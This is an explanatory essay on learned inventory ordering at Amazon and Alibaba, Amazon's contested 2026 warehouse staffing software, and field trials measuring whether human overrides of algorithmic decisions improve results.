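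Training runs the network through simulated weeks that replay past demand. Suppose a product sells for 10 and costs 6, and a week starts with 50 units in stock. The network orders 30 more, and customers want 45 that week. The reward is revenue minus the cost of the order, or 45 × 10 − 30 × 6 = 270, and five units remain until the order arrives. If the delivery is late and customers want 45 again the next week, the company loses 40 sales. Training adds up rewards over many weeks, so it penalises a small order that saves money at first but causes a shortage later.

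Replaying past data assumes that an order does not change what customers want, how long suppliers take or what competitors charge. If that holds, one product's history can be used to test any ordering policy, but recorded robot traffic cannot be used this way to test new routes. Stock arithmetic is also simple enough for the program to calculate how a small change in each of the network's parameters would alter the total reward, and then adjust all the parameters at once.

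The sales data do not show how much customers would have bought when a product was out of stock. Madeka and colleagues estimated this missed demand from page views. If 1,000 people viewed a product while it was unavailable, and 5% of viewers normally buy it, the estimate is 50 units. Without this correction, a model could treat low sales during a shortage as low demand.

The researchers trained the network on two years of weekly data for 80,000 products and tested it on 19 later weeks. They compared each method with an imaginary buyer who knew the future perfectly. When the test started from stock levels set by the newsvendor rule, the learned policy earned 79% of that buyer's reward and the rule earned 65%. A simple adjustment for delivery times raised the rule's result to 74%, closing almost two thirds of the gap.

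Stronger evidence comes from a live trial in which Amazon randomly divided 10,000 products between the learned policy and its existing system for 26 weeks. Products under the learned policy had about 12% less stock, give or take six percentage points, with no detectable difference in revenue. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference came from the choice of products. Amazon ran the trial itself and did not publish the underlying data.

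### Learned ordering in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning has often given disappointing results in this field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes earlier work in which it matched good rules of thumb on classic stock problems only after extensive tuning. Recent projects therefore build more inventory theory into the network. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) took this approach at Amazon, with a training method based on the one from 2022.

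The largest deployment with published details is at Alibaba. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that since October 2025 one learned policy has set orders for all the products Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site. That covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba.

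Alibaba's network sets a target for total stock, and the program subtracts what the company already has or has ordered to get the size of the new order. If the target is 500 and 420 units are in stock or on their way, the order is 80. The network calculates the target from recent sales and forecasts, setting the weight given to each. This design makes absurd orders less likely early in training. It also lets a planner question the target, because she may have a view on whether 500 is a sensible stock level even if she cannot follow the network's calculations.

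Alibaba reports three field results:

- In July 2024 it tried the policy on 10% of its imported products. Stock turned over 9.5 days faster than the change in other imported products would have predicted, and shortages fell slightly. But the company had picked products with serious stock problems, and some of those might have improved anyway.
- In April 2025, after a much wider launch, products spent one day less in stock if imported and two days less if domestic, with no clear change in shortages. The comparison was with a simulation of the old software. Alibaba estimates that this cut its stock by 350 million yuan, out of an assumed 5 billion, and saves about 13 million yuan a year in the cost of capital.
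- In July and August 2025 imported products spent 20% less time in stock than a year earlier, though other changes during the year could explain part of the difference.

The April result is the best guide to what the policy does for ordinary products. It shows a real gain, but a much smaller one than the pilot suggested.

Other deployments are far smaller. *ORPR* (2025) reports that a learned model managed 331 products at JD.com, another Chinese retailer, in October 2025 after a 30-day field trial. The researchers did not report shortage rates for the trial because they could not tell from sales data how much customers would have bought had the products been in stock.

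### How one setting changes thousands of orders

Under the newsvendor rule, a planner can change an order without touching it, by changing the costs. She can also put a price on storage space. When a building is nearly full, the software charges each product a fee for every unit it holds, and products that benefit least from extra stock give up the most space. Economists call such a fee a shadow price, because it guides the calculation but nobody pays it. With a shadow price, the rule becomes

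chance that stock covers demand = (shortage cost − storage price) ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

The table applies it to the shampoo, with a surplus cost of 1 throughout.

| Shortage cost | Storage price | Chance that stock covers demand | Order up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 75% | 113 |
| 9 | 0 | 90% | 126 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 9 | 1 | 80% | 117 |

A storage price of 1 removes 13 bottles when a shortage costs 3, but only 9 when a shortage costs 9. If a company sold 10,000 products like the one with the shortage cost of 3, the same storage price would remove about 130,000 units. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) also applies one price to all products, and the response differs by product.

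Amazon's planning system, which went live in 2020, works on a similar principle. Amazon's scientists calculate a cost for storage and for the flow of goods at each building, then use those costs to set stock levels across the network. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) describes another Amazon project, which automates the choice of price. People decide how much space to allow, and a neural network forecasts the prices that would keep total stock within a target.

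Xie and colleagues say that shortage costs are hard to measure because nobody can observe unmet demand directly. In their offline tests, Alibaba instead treated a one-percentage-point drop in days ending in a shortage as worth about two days' less time in stock. By that measure, a policy that cuts time in stock by three days but adds one point of shortages is an improvement. If Alibaba decided that a point was worth four days, the same policy would be worse overall, and training would favour larger orders. Managers' goals for availability and turnover automatically become weights in the reward. A new goal presumably takes full effect only when the company retrains the policy, which it aims to do about every six weeks.

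A wrong setting is harder to notice than a wrong order. If a planner types 1,130 instead of 113, the mistake is obvious when the truck arrives. But setting the shortage cost too low shrinks thousands of orders by a few units each, and each order still looks reasonable. She would need to compare results across many products to find the cause.

Some designs keep people closer to individual decisions. In *Flowr* (2026), a system for supermarket chains, software plans how much stock each shop receives, and a person approves the plan before warehouse teams get their instructions. In one design from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a person can respond to a proposed order, which resembles a recommendation. In another, she gives only general guidance and a language model sets each order, so she influences orders through her instructions, much as she would through a cost setting.

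### Hands off the wheel

Amazon went through this change during the 2010s. Its vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's products to buy, negotiate the price and place the orders. According to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, senior leaders began examining whether people needed to do this work in 2012. Standard machine-learning methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon needed forecasts for 20 million. Its scientists tested new formulas by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with human buyers' results.

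The first usable forecasts appeared as advice in the managers' ordering tools. In 2015 the project was named "Hands off the Wheel", and senior leaders set targets for the share of retail decisions that software should make on its own. Amazon discouraged manual changes and required a more senior manager to approve some of them.

The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report based on accounts from current and former employees, describes a case like the shampoo campaign. At first, a manager could easily raise an order when a brand told Amazon about a coming marketing push. Later, managers had to justify such changes and became reluctant to make them. Amazon had moved from recommendations towards enforcement, and managers lost discretion even where they could still override the software.

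Elaine Kwon, a former vendor manager, told Bloomberg that the automated approach was "a better model", though she also told Kantrowitz about the loss of freedom. Former employees' accounts support the claim that the software became accurate. But the case for restricting overrides depends on whether orders turned out better or worse when managers changed them, and the accounts contain no figures on that. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field study of shop managers, found that they often delayed or inflated the orders that software recommended.

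People also had to correct the data used in the forecasts. When the software failed to predict sales of white socks, a review found 58,000 colour categories in Amazon's data, many of them caused by misspellings, according to another extract in TheWrap. Standardising the colours fixed the forecast. If a manager had overridden the sock order instead, that would have corrected one product but left the errors in the data.

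According to an Amazon page that draws on Kantrowitz's work, the company presents the programme as a way to free employees to work on new products, not to cut jobs. Amazon executives later used the same phrase for a talk, covered by Amazon Science, about a system that decides what to buy, how much to buy and where to put it. Managers who stop placing orders may lose the skill to do so, which would matter most when the software fails.

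### March 2020

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, demand moved outside the range of past data. For three to four weeks, sales of packaged consumer goods on Amazon in North America and Europe stayed above the records set on Prime Day and in Cyber Week 2019, according to Edge by Ascential's *How Has COVID-19 Impacted Amazon?*. Amazon prepares for Prime Day months ahead and chooses the discounts itself, but it had no such warning of the pandemic.

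The newsvendor example shows why changing the costs would not have been enough. Suppose 300 people want the shampoo, which is ten standard deviations above the mean. The company has 113 bottles, so it is 187 short. Increasing the shortage cost from 3 to 99 would raise the stock level to only 147, because the rule still relies on a forecast in which demand for 300 bottles is practically impossible. Someone has to replace the forecast or decide directly which goods come first.

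More data from normal years would not have solved the problem either. In their theoretical case for replay, Madeka and colleagues treat each product as an independent sample, so 80,000 products provide 80,000 separate histories. But the pandemic changed demand for many products at once, and none of those histories contained such a shock because the data ended in August 2019. Limits on space pose a similar difficulty because they apply to a whole building. In its 2024 study of capacity control, Amazon acknowledges that it has only one history of those limits to learn from.

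Walmart's managers use ordering software that recommends how much of each product to buy. They saw its recommendations begin to change more often, according to *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don’t work* (2020), an article from The Verge.

Amazon's best-documented response was a rule based on product categories, which stopped independent sellers in the United States and Europe from creating new shipments of most products to its warehouses from 17 March until 5 April. *Amazon Limiting Vendor Shipments to Essentials Amid Coronavirus Pandemic* listed six priority categories: baby products, health and household goods, beauty and personal care, groceries, industrial and scientific supplies, and pet supplies. According to Retail Dive, Amazon accepted shipments that sellers had created before 17 March and kept filling customers' orders from existing stock. The World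 Economic Forum's *Amazon warehouses will receive only vital supplies in the U.S. and Europe* (2020) explained that sellers of other goods could run out of stock or ship directly to customers.

Amazon judged each product by its listing on the site and did not accept requests to reclassify it, according to Tinuiti, a marketing agency. A seller who knew that hospitals needed a product in an excluded category had no obvious way to get it admitted. By early April, Amazon was selectively admitting more products, a spokesperson told The Markup (2020).

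Less is public about Amazon's own purchases. *Amazon Temporarily Prioritizing Products for Inbound Shipments to Amazon*, a consultant's summary, reports that suppliers received notice of smaller or paused orders for non-essential goods. This fits the category rule for independent sellers, but the summary is a weak source. The rule is good evidence that people changed the priorities, but it doesn't show how often staff corrected individual automatic orders by hand. Amazon has not published that figure or how wrong those orders were.

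Amazon's planners also adapted their software. Amazon Web Services' *How peak events like Prime Day helped Amazon navigate the pandemic* describes a tool for controlling warehouse capacity that they had run for about eight weeks a year in perhaps two countries, but ran all year in about a dozen during the pandemic. They rebuilt it to update its settings continually from past data, and ran simulations on less than 5% of the stock to predict how the rest would respond. They also changed the stock-control software to prioritize products that customers need quickly, such as baby food, over those that can wait, such as a camera lens. In March 2020 Amazon had enforced a similar priority with a list of six categories.

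## Three views of who should decide

Amazon's stock software at first advised managers and later came close to enforcing its recommendations. By 2026 the company was planning a similar change in staffing, and some warehouse managers were resisting it. Business Insider reported the dispute in June and July 2026, based on internal planning documents and workplace chats on Slack. Public information about the staffing software comes from those leaks, other outlets' retellings of the reports, and Amazon's replies. No independent researcher appears to have tested the software.

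### Amazon's staffing software

Two of the three tools in the dispute are DOPLERS, which works out a staffing plan, and Full Facility Load Balancing, which recommends moving workers between areas as the flow of packages changes. According to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish account of the documents, Full Facility Load Balancing combines package volumes, forecasts and other operating data, and recalculates about every three minutes. It could therefore recommend moving workers about 200 times in a ten-hour shift.

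Right Station Link, called Right Link Station in some accounts, covers workers in support roles. They check in through a wearable device, and Amazon uses the data to track their hours and reduce unproductive time. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) tests system for warehouse staff to track check-ins* puts the labour in these roles at about 85 million hours and $2.8 billion.

In its documents, Amazon estimated that introducing load balancing widely could save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the dollar figure appears to be the labour cost of the recovered hours. At 2,000 hours a year per job, those hours equal about 3,500 full-time jobs, or roughly 0.2% of Amazon's workforce. Much of the lost time came from people waiting at stations that had temporarily run out of work. Filling that time saves money only if Amazon schedules fewer hours or ships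 more packages with the same staff.

*亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (IT Home, 2026) reports that some managers ignored the recommendations, while others asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls or wanted the head of each warehouse to have that power. Amazon's documents also describe warehouses that kept too many people on a task, hid hours by editing time records, and used loopholes to get around the rules. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked for it to be turned off at once and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to suspend it, according to newmoney's *Amazon*.

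Amazon concluded that good recommendations were necessary but not sufficient, because manual changes and old habits undermined even the best models. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," according to a planning document quoted in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks (*Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, 2026). The company's roadmap included limits on how far managers could depart from the software's recommendations. For example, the software might recommend 20 people for packing and let the manager choose any number from 18 to 22.

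One of Amazon's measures of success for 2026 was fewer manual changes to staffing. This is a poor guide to whether staffing has improved, because Amazon could meet the target by blocking every manual change, including the ones that would have prevented a late truck.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July story was wrong. A spokesperson said the company was piloting the technology at a small number of US warehouses to help managers adjust staffing to package volume. According to the spokesperson, managers still made the final decisions, and the software gave them better information. Its purpose was to make staffing more consistent, not to replace their judgement.

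The spokesperson also disputed the evidence, saying that some of the quoted views came from an early planning document that recorded individual observations from the pilot and did not describe the current system. The spokesperson said the problems were neither widespread nor persistent, and that the Slack channel included only a few managers and existed to collect constructive feedback. Amazon said it would use test results and employees' comments to refine the software before any wider launch, that its expansion plans could still change, and that it was inappropriate to draw broad conclusions at this stage. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), Amazon had called the savings figures inaccurate in June and said they came from hypothetical models, not real productivity.

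Much of this is compatible with the documents, since managers can have the final say during a pilot even if the planners intend to restrict it later. But Amazon had tested enforcement at least once, so "better information" doesn't fully describe what the software did. The reply and the documents also give different impressions of scale. Dagens PS reports a plan to reach every robotised distribution centre in North America within the year, while IT Home mentions dozens of fulfilment and sorting centres. Amazon has not published how many sites took part, how often managers overrode the software, or what happened when they did.

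In August, BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* still described the same resistance. No later report appears to show whether Amazon has moved to hard enforcement or given it up.

Business Insider found two management philosophies in the documents, one relying on managers' judgement and the other on software. Unions and many labour scholars hold a third view, that workers need a say.

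### The case for enforcement

A manager in packing sees mainly her own area, but the software has data on the whole building. This matters because a building can ship packages only as fast as its slowest stage. Suppose 30 packers each handle 60 packages an hour and 15 sorters each handle 100. Packing can process 1,800 an hour and sorting 1,500, so the building ships 1,500. If two packers move to sorting, packing can process 1,680 and sorting 1,700, so the building ships 1,680, or 12% more.

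People can have an overall view too. In 2021 Bloomberg Businessweek described a command desk at BFI4, an Amazon warehouse near Seattle, where a manager followed robots, workers and conveyors on nine screens. A supporter of enforcement can correctly reply that one person may notice a queue but cannot compare every possible set of moves across the building every few minutes. But the software's designers chose the three-minute interval, and a warehouse may not need 20 staffing plans an hour.

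The next part of the argument is that managers hoard staff. In the packing example, the move helps the building but cuts packing's own output from 1,800 to 1,680, so a manager whose appraisal depends on packing has a reason to refuse. The leaked messages partly support this charge, since some managers wanted to keep extra people to protect their area's productivity. Others believed the work needed more people than the software recommended. A count of overrides doesn't show whether a manager is protecting her figures or knows that a delayed truck is about to arrive.

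Amazon could judge managers on the whole building's output, which might reduce hoarding but would probably not end it. BFI4 had 110 salaried managers in 2021, and if all of them shared the credit for the building's results, each would gain little by giving up her own staff.

Supporters also argue that the company cannot get the promised gain unless managers follow the plan. Following only part of it can make matters worse. Suppose the plan moves three people from receiving to packing and three others from packing to sorting. The packing manager accepts the new arrivals but refuses to release anyone. Receiving has lost three people, sorting has gained none, and packing has three more than it needs. This is a good reason to treat linked moves as one decision, but a weaker reason to block overrides altogether, because the head of the building could accept or reject the whole set.

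Amazon's planners also claimed that nobody could meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions, according to a document described in El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*. Accuracy is indeed hard to measure when managers can reject recommendations. Suppose the software recommends 100 moves, managers accept 60, and 54 of those turn out well. The software was right in 90% of the accepted cases, but nobody knows how the other 40 moves would have turned out. Its accuracy across all 100 could be anywhere from 54%, if all 40 would have gone badly, to 94%, if all would have gone well. Where it probably lies in that range depends on why managers rejected the moves.

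Amazon could also test the software's plan without enforcing it everywhere. It could enforce the plan on randomly chosen shifts and compare them with shifts on which managers decide, much as it tested its learned ordering policy on randomly chosen products. It can check some forecasts without enforcing anything, for instance by comparing the number of packages the software predicted from incoming trucks with the number that arrived. If Amazon enforced the plan everywhere permanently, it would no longer see how well managers' own decisions worked.

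### What happened with AutoFlow

Amazon has some experience of asking managers to leave decisions to software. From about 2014, it brought staff who planned labour on spreadsheets to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. Early versions sometimes recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

In spring 2019, executives told managers at BFI4 to rely on AutoFlow's recommendations, which refreshed every 15 minutes. Managers could override the program if they saw something go wrong, but they were mostly supposed to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, told Bloomberg Businessweek that his team "would operate better than the software." He said the early message was to "let the train run into the wall" so that the developers could learn from it.

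At first AutoFlow overreacted to modest changes in demand, sending workers to new stations and then calling them back a couple of hours later. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the software improved over time, and that Amazon later moved troubleshooting from individual warehouses to an office in Arizona that could monitor several at once.

Supporters of enforcement can cite this as a case where the software improved after managers stopped correcting it. But the account gives no figures on throughput or overrides, and it does not establish that the software improved because managers left it alone. Engineers might have learned as much from a record of each override and the reason for it. Managers in the 2026 pilot also complained that software overreacted to short lulls, so Amazon had either not applied the lesson to the new tools or not yet adjusted them well enough.

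### The case for managers' discretion

Managers who defend their discretion start from floor knowledge. The lull is their clearest example. Moving a worker takes time, because she has to stop, walk to another area and sign in, then do the same on the way back. If a lull lasts L minutes and each transfer takes t minutes, the most working time the company can gain is

time gained = L − 2t

If moving a worker takes four minutes each way, moving her during a one-hour lull gains 52 minutes of work, and moving her during a ten-minute lull gains two. Moving her during a five-minute lull loses three minutes, because packages start arriving again before she gets back. Software that recalculates every three minutes can detect the drop in packages quickly, but it has to predict how long the drop will last. A manager may know that the team upstream has just cleared a jam and that packages will start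 arriving again in five minutes.

Engineers could prevent some of the errors by adding data on jams or setting the program to wait before moving anyone. The defender of discretion can answer that the list of relevant facts has no end. After jams, the next missing fact may be a spill, a broken scanner or a new team that works slowly. Someone has to notice each fact and enter it, often faster than a manager could keep two people where they are.

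Managers also complained in the messages that the software took people away from urgent areas and stopped managers from reassigning idle workers, and that workers could not receive new tasks while systems synchronised. One manager blamed the automatic staffing changes for packages that kept circulating through the building because nobody processed them the first time. Some of these problems look like faults that engineers can repair. Those would justify an override only until the repair, whereas the argument from floor knowledge could still apply after the pilot.

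Managers also claim to know what individual workers can do. One asked on Slack whether the software took into account that "Henry", a tall, heavy man, was much better at "chasing" than "Henrietta", a small woman of 67. A program that counts each as one person may send the wrong one. If an area needs someone who can handle 90 packages an hour and gets someone who can handle 30, the plan fails even though the headcount is right.

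This example also shows a risk in relying on managers, whose knowledge can include stereotypes. The manager described Henrietta by her age, height and weight, which alone do not establish how well she works. Amazon could replace such judgements with records of each worker's speed at each task, but collecting them would require closer monitoring. Fast picking might also be a poor predictor of how someone copes with an unfamiliar job.

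Managers may not know their workers well. BFI4 had 3,500 workers in 2021, about 32 for each salaried manager. A former shift supervisor in Oregon told Bloomberg Businessweek that hundreds of people reported to him and he had no time to get to know them. Frontline workers often struggled to name the manager of their building. Discretion may therefore belong with people closer to the work, such as the process assistant in Tracy who sends colleagues to jams. Alicia Boler Davis, who ran Amazon's warehouses at the time, hoped automation would let managers spend more time on safety and people. They might then learn more about the floor, but under hard enforcement they could not use that knowledge to change a staffing plan.

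The remaining argument is about accountability. According to Shopifreaks' July article, it is hard to make managers trust software while holding them responsible for its decisions. Suppose the software moves five people out of packing at two o'clock, the manager objects, and a truck leaves late at four. If she could not stop the move, it seems unfair to hold her responsible for the delay.

The company could adjust her targets to the staff she had. This would help, but she would still be responsible for how well the remaining people worked, and it would be hard to separate their performance from the effect of the move. Managers have always had to accept some decisions from above, such as a director's order to lend staff to another department. But a manager can explain a problem to a director, who can change the order before the truck is due. If software blocks her override, she has no such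 chance unless the company provides someone she can reach in time. Fairness therefore requires at least a quick appeal and a record of her objection, though it does not by itself establish that she should have the final decision.

### The case for workers' voice

A worker has little reason to prefer a manager's decision to the software's if both work towards the same targets. When workers at an Amazon warehouse in Alabama tried to unionise, they complained about productivity goals that algorithms helped to recommend and managers imposed. Brown (2021), an Amazon worker who testified to a US Senate committee, described managers monitoring where workers were and how long they spent on tasks. She said that even a pause to wipe away sweat could lead to a written warning. The power to override the software would not have protected her from a manager who wanted the same pace.

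Managers' discretion can still help workers by accident. An area with two spare people is easier to work in, and a few minutes without packages give everyone a chance to recover. Load balancing is meant to fill those minutes with work. Shopifreaks complains that it will leave employees without a moment's reprieve. That is a prediction, not a finding from the pilot, but the savings estimate appears to omit this harm. Supporters of workers' voice would add that a break is insecure if it depends on a manager hoarding staff, because she can end it whenever her own targets become harder to meet.

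They also argue that workers know things that neither managers nor software reliably take into account. A worker knows when her shoulder hurts or a shelf seems unstable. One Nevada warehouse worker told Bloomberg Businessweek that colleagues had overloaded shelves to the point that the shelves might collapse, and that she had to do unsafe things to meet her targets. Amazon can reply that it already asks employees for feedback and intends to use it to improve the staffing tools.

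But a company can collect feedback without acting on it. *Amazon's Organizing Map* (Press, 2026) describes documents from a labour case in British Columbia that show Amazon ranked warehouses by the risk that workers would unionise. At a New York site, the company's records listed complaints about pay, time off in bad weather, and shortages of harnesses, scanners and batteries. Workers' reports of a scanner shortage are useful for running a warehouse. Amazon recorded them in a document about union risk, which does not show whether anyone also told the people who could order more scanners.

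The Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, reported that an internal Amazon project recommended changing how workers are disciplined over speed to reduce injuries, and that Amazon's leaders rejected the recommendations. Supporters of workers' voice see this as a reason to want rights that management cannot set aside. But the committee was investigating Amazon's injury record and did not test whether a union or workers' council would have chosen better rules.

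Staffing software depends on data about workers, so monitoring is part of the same argument. The Right Station Link check-ins may make the hours of support staff more accurate, but the company could also use them to question an individual's absence from a station. Rosenblum (2026) reports in *Amazon is deploying AI to spy on its workers and bust unions* that internal documents in a Canadian labour board case show how closely Amazon tracks its workers. Our Data Bodies' *Tracked and Targeted* draws on conversations with 21 current and former Amazon workers, and one of its themes is that surveillance leaves workers blamed for productivity problems. The group is too small to establish how common this experience is, but it does suggest why workers might want a say over what the company records and how long it keeps the data.

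Workers cannot vote on a new staffing plan every three minutes, but their representatives could negotiate limits in advance, such as no more than three moves per shift, at least an hour at each station, and no discipline based on check-in data alone. Engineers could put the limits on moves into the software as constraints, much as they keep robots out of a closed area. The company could then run the program with and without each constraint to estimate its cost, and both sides could use that estimate in bargaining.

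These limits would have drawbacks. A minimum of an hour at each station might leave some people idle while others struggled with a backlog. Workers would also disagree, because some may welcome a change of task while others want to stay where they are. Some may not want a union to speak for them, and the Alabama campaign failed. Elected committees or legal rights could give workers a say without a union, but workers would still need enough power to make management follow the agreed rules.

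### The facts that divide the three views

The cases for enforcement and discretion depend heavily on whether managers' overrides of the software improve staffing. If overrides usually make staffing worse, floor knowledge is too rare or too unreliable to justify broad discretion. Amazon's plan would remove useful corrections if overrides usually make it better. Managers may also be better at judging a jam and software better at dividing staff on an ordinary afternoon, which would favour restricting some overrides and protecting others.

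The views also differ on how much knowledge of the warehouse floor engineers can turn into data. If a few more inputs would prevent most errors, the managers' case weakens with each version of the software, but if the important facts keep changing, a person will have to stay involved. Supporters of workers' voice would also ask how much extra monitoring each improvement requires. A feed of truck arrivals needs no personal data, but a model of each worker's abilities needs a great deal.

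If managers do not have time to judge a plan that changes every three minutes, people who want managers to have discretion would have to ask for fewer recommendations or more managers, as well as an override button.

The case for workers' voice depends on what the company does with the time saved and how managers use their authority. The company might schedule fewer hours or expect the same staff to handle more packages. Managers might use overrides to give tired people lighter work, or mainly to meet their targets. If overrides did protect workers from harm, there would be less difference between managers' discretion and workers' voice. Even if throughput rose, workers could still reasonably ask for part of the gain as slower work, longer breaks or higher pay.

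## Whether people improve decisions when they override the software

No published experiment appears to test overrides of staffing software like Amazon's. The closest evidence comes from trials in which people could override software that gave packing instructions in Alibaba's warehouses, generated orders for vending machines, chose which car parts shops keep, or set discounts on clothes. Only the packing trial took place in a warehouse. Results were mixed on whether overrides help on average, but fairly consistent on which ones help.

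### Packers and bigger boxes

Alibaba's packing software tells each worker which items to put in which box, and in what order, to limit wasted space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2022) that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. They usually used a larger box than the software had specified, which takes more time and cardboard.

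Some packers overrode the software because they knew something it didn't and had found a better way to pack. Others disliked a complicated arrangement, could not manage it or chose not to follow it exactly. WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) gives a box with many or unusually shaped items as an example of such an arrangement. Either reason can lead to the same larger box, so a count of deviations doesn't show how often the packers knew better.

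The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and the software changed its instructions for those packages in advance, rather than trying to make packers obey. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the new software or the original. The trial ran for two weeks in 2018 and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to an earlier abstract of the same paper. Among the packages the model had picked out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

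If a package takes a minute to pack, 4.5% of that time is less than three seconds. Alibaba packs so many that WashU Olin estimates it could save more than $2.6 million a year. The trial is good evidence that a company can improve its instructions by studying how workers depart from them. It doesn't measure the value of an individual override, because packers in both groups could still take a bigger box.

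### Car parts that merchants refused to drop

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested overrides more directly at a retailer of car parts. The retailer's software used local car registrations, the weather and each product's history to flag slow-selling products for removal from its shops. The merchants who chose the stock overrode more than half of these proposals. For 12 months, the company followed the merchants' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others, which the researchers picked at random.

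In a trial covering more than 30,000 car parts, shops that followed people's overrides of the software made 5.77% less profit, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*. But for new products whose sales were still growing, overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because most car parts are older.

Merchants could get information about new parts that the software lacked. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, so manufacturers learn which parts fail before ordinary shops do. Merchants told the researchers that they often discussed such things with suppliers. A new part also has no sales history for the software to learn from.

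*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a later trial at a chain that also sells spare parts. Merchants could correct the software's demand forecast but not its final decision, because the stock algorithm did the rest of the calculation. Kesavan and colleagues found that this raised profit by 4.92% compared with automation alone.

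One possible reason for the opposite results is that correcting a forecast adds a fact and leaves the arithmetic to the software, as entering the shampoo campaign in the data would. But the two trials also involved different decisions and products. A trial of both designs on the same products would be needed to settle the question.

Even in the successful trial, most corrections achieved little. The 24 merchants were responsible for 17,476 products, about 730 each. Kesavan and colleagues divided the products into ten equal groups by the profit margin they had earned the year before. The top two groups accounted for 97% of the net gain, and in two of the lower groups the corrections clearly reduced profit. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for about 82% of established products with high margins and 79% of those with low margins. They could have skipped thousands of corrections at little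 or no cost to the company.

### Why good information can make a forecast worse

A merchant can know something useful and still do harm, because each correction also adds her own errors. Kesavan and colleagues derive a condition for when a correction makes forecast errors less variable:

covariance of correction and software's error < −½ × variance of corrections

The covariance is negative when corrections tend to go against the software's errors, for example by lowering forecasts that are too high. For the corrections to help overall, it must be negative enough to outweigh the noise they add. In the trial it was about −2,065, well below the threshold of −1,181, so the information in the merchants' corrections outweighed the noise.

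Suppose the software's forecast is always wrong by 10 units and equally likely to be too high or too low. A merchant moves every forecast by 10 units and picks the right direction 70% of the time. When she is right the error disappears, and when she is wrong it doubles to 20. Her average squared error is 0.3 × 400 = 120, compared with 100 for the software alone. She needs to be right more than 75% of the time to improve on the software by this measure.

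Squared error counts one mistake of 20 units as heavily as four mistakes of 10. That weighting suits a warehouse where a large surplus blocks the aisles. If cost instead rises in proportion to the error, the average error is what matters, and the merchant cuts it from 10 units to 6. She helps whenever she is right more than half the time. A company that judges overrides only by forecast accuracy may therefore forbid some that make money. Kesavan and colleagues also warn that accuracy and profit can diverge.

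### Discounts at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, uses software to set a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the software to cut prices further, but they always set the same discount in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue in the period studied. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

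Zalando ran two trials in which managers proposed discounts as usual and the company blocked a random selection of them. The first was a pilot that covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days, without the managers' knowledge. To limit the commercial risk, it included only the worse half of overrides, judged by comparing the profit margins that Zalando's software predicted at the manager's price and at the software's price. The second trial covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and included overrides regardless of their predicted quality.

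The table gives the effect of blocking overrides on products that would otherwise have received them.

| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, worse half by predicted margin | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second trial, all overrides | −39% | −38% | −13% (unclear) |
| Second trial, worse half | −27% | −21% | +11% (unclear) |
| Second trial, better half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

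"Unclear" means the estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect of zero. The 237% is large partly because the base was low. The pilot's products fell into two groups by predicted quality, and one group would have made a loss with overrides in place.

In the second trial, blocking the better half of overrides cost Zalando about a third of the profit on those products, while blocking the worse half may have gained a little. A company that looked only at the average might have concluded that its managers made no difference.

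Both trials were also too short to capture the whole effect of a discount. When Zalando blocked a discount, it sold far fewer clothes, so more remained in stock. It might later have sold that stock at a better price or cleared it at a loss at the end of the season. Two weeks of profit data can't show which happened, so overrides meant to prevent overstocking could look worse than they were.

### When people know better

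The case for overrides is clearest for new products. At the car-parts retailer, overrides improved results for growing product lines. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, also found that managers could improve forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions highly uncertain. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* lists a supplier's strike, bad weather and a competitor's supply problems as examples of events that are useful to know about. In a warehouse, the equivalent might be a new packing line, a scanner that has just broken, or a delay that a truck driver has phoned in.

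Sudden change alone is a weaker reason to override software than it seems. Researchers at Alibaba and the University of Chicago compared software with human buyers, and Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers* reports that software can do better during severe disruption, partly because people overreact to risk. Amazon's staff did have to restrict incoming goods by category in March 2020, but they were deciding which products mattered most, and a better forecast would not have made that decision for them. People may also hear of a change before it appears in the data, then react too strongly once it does.

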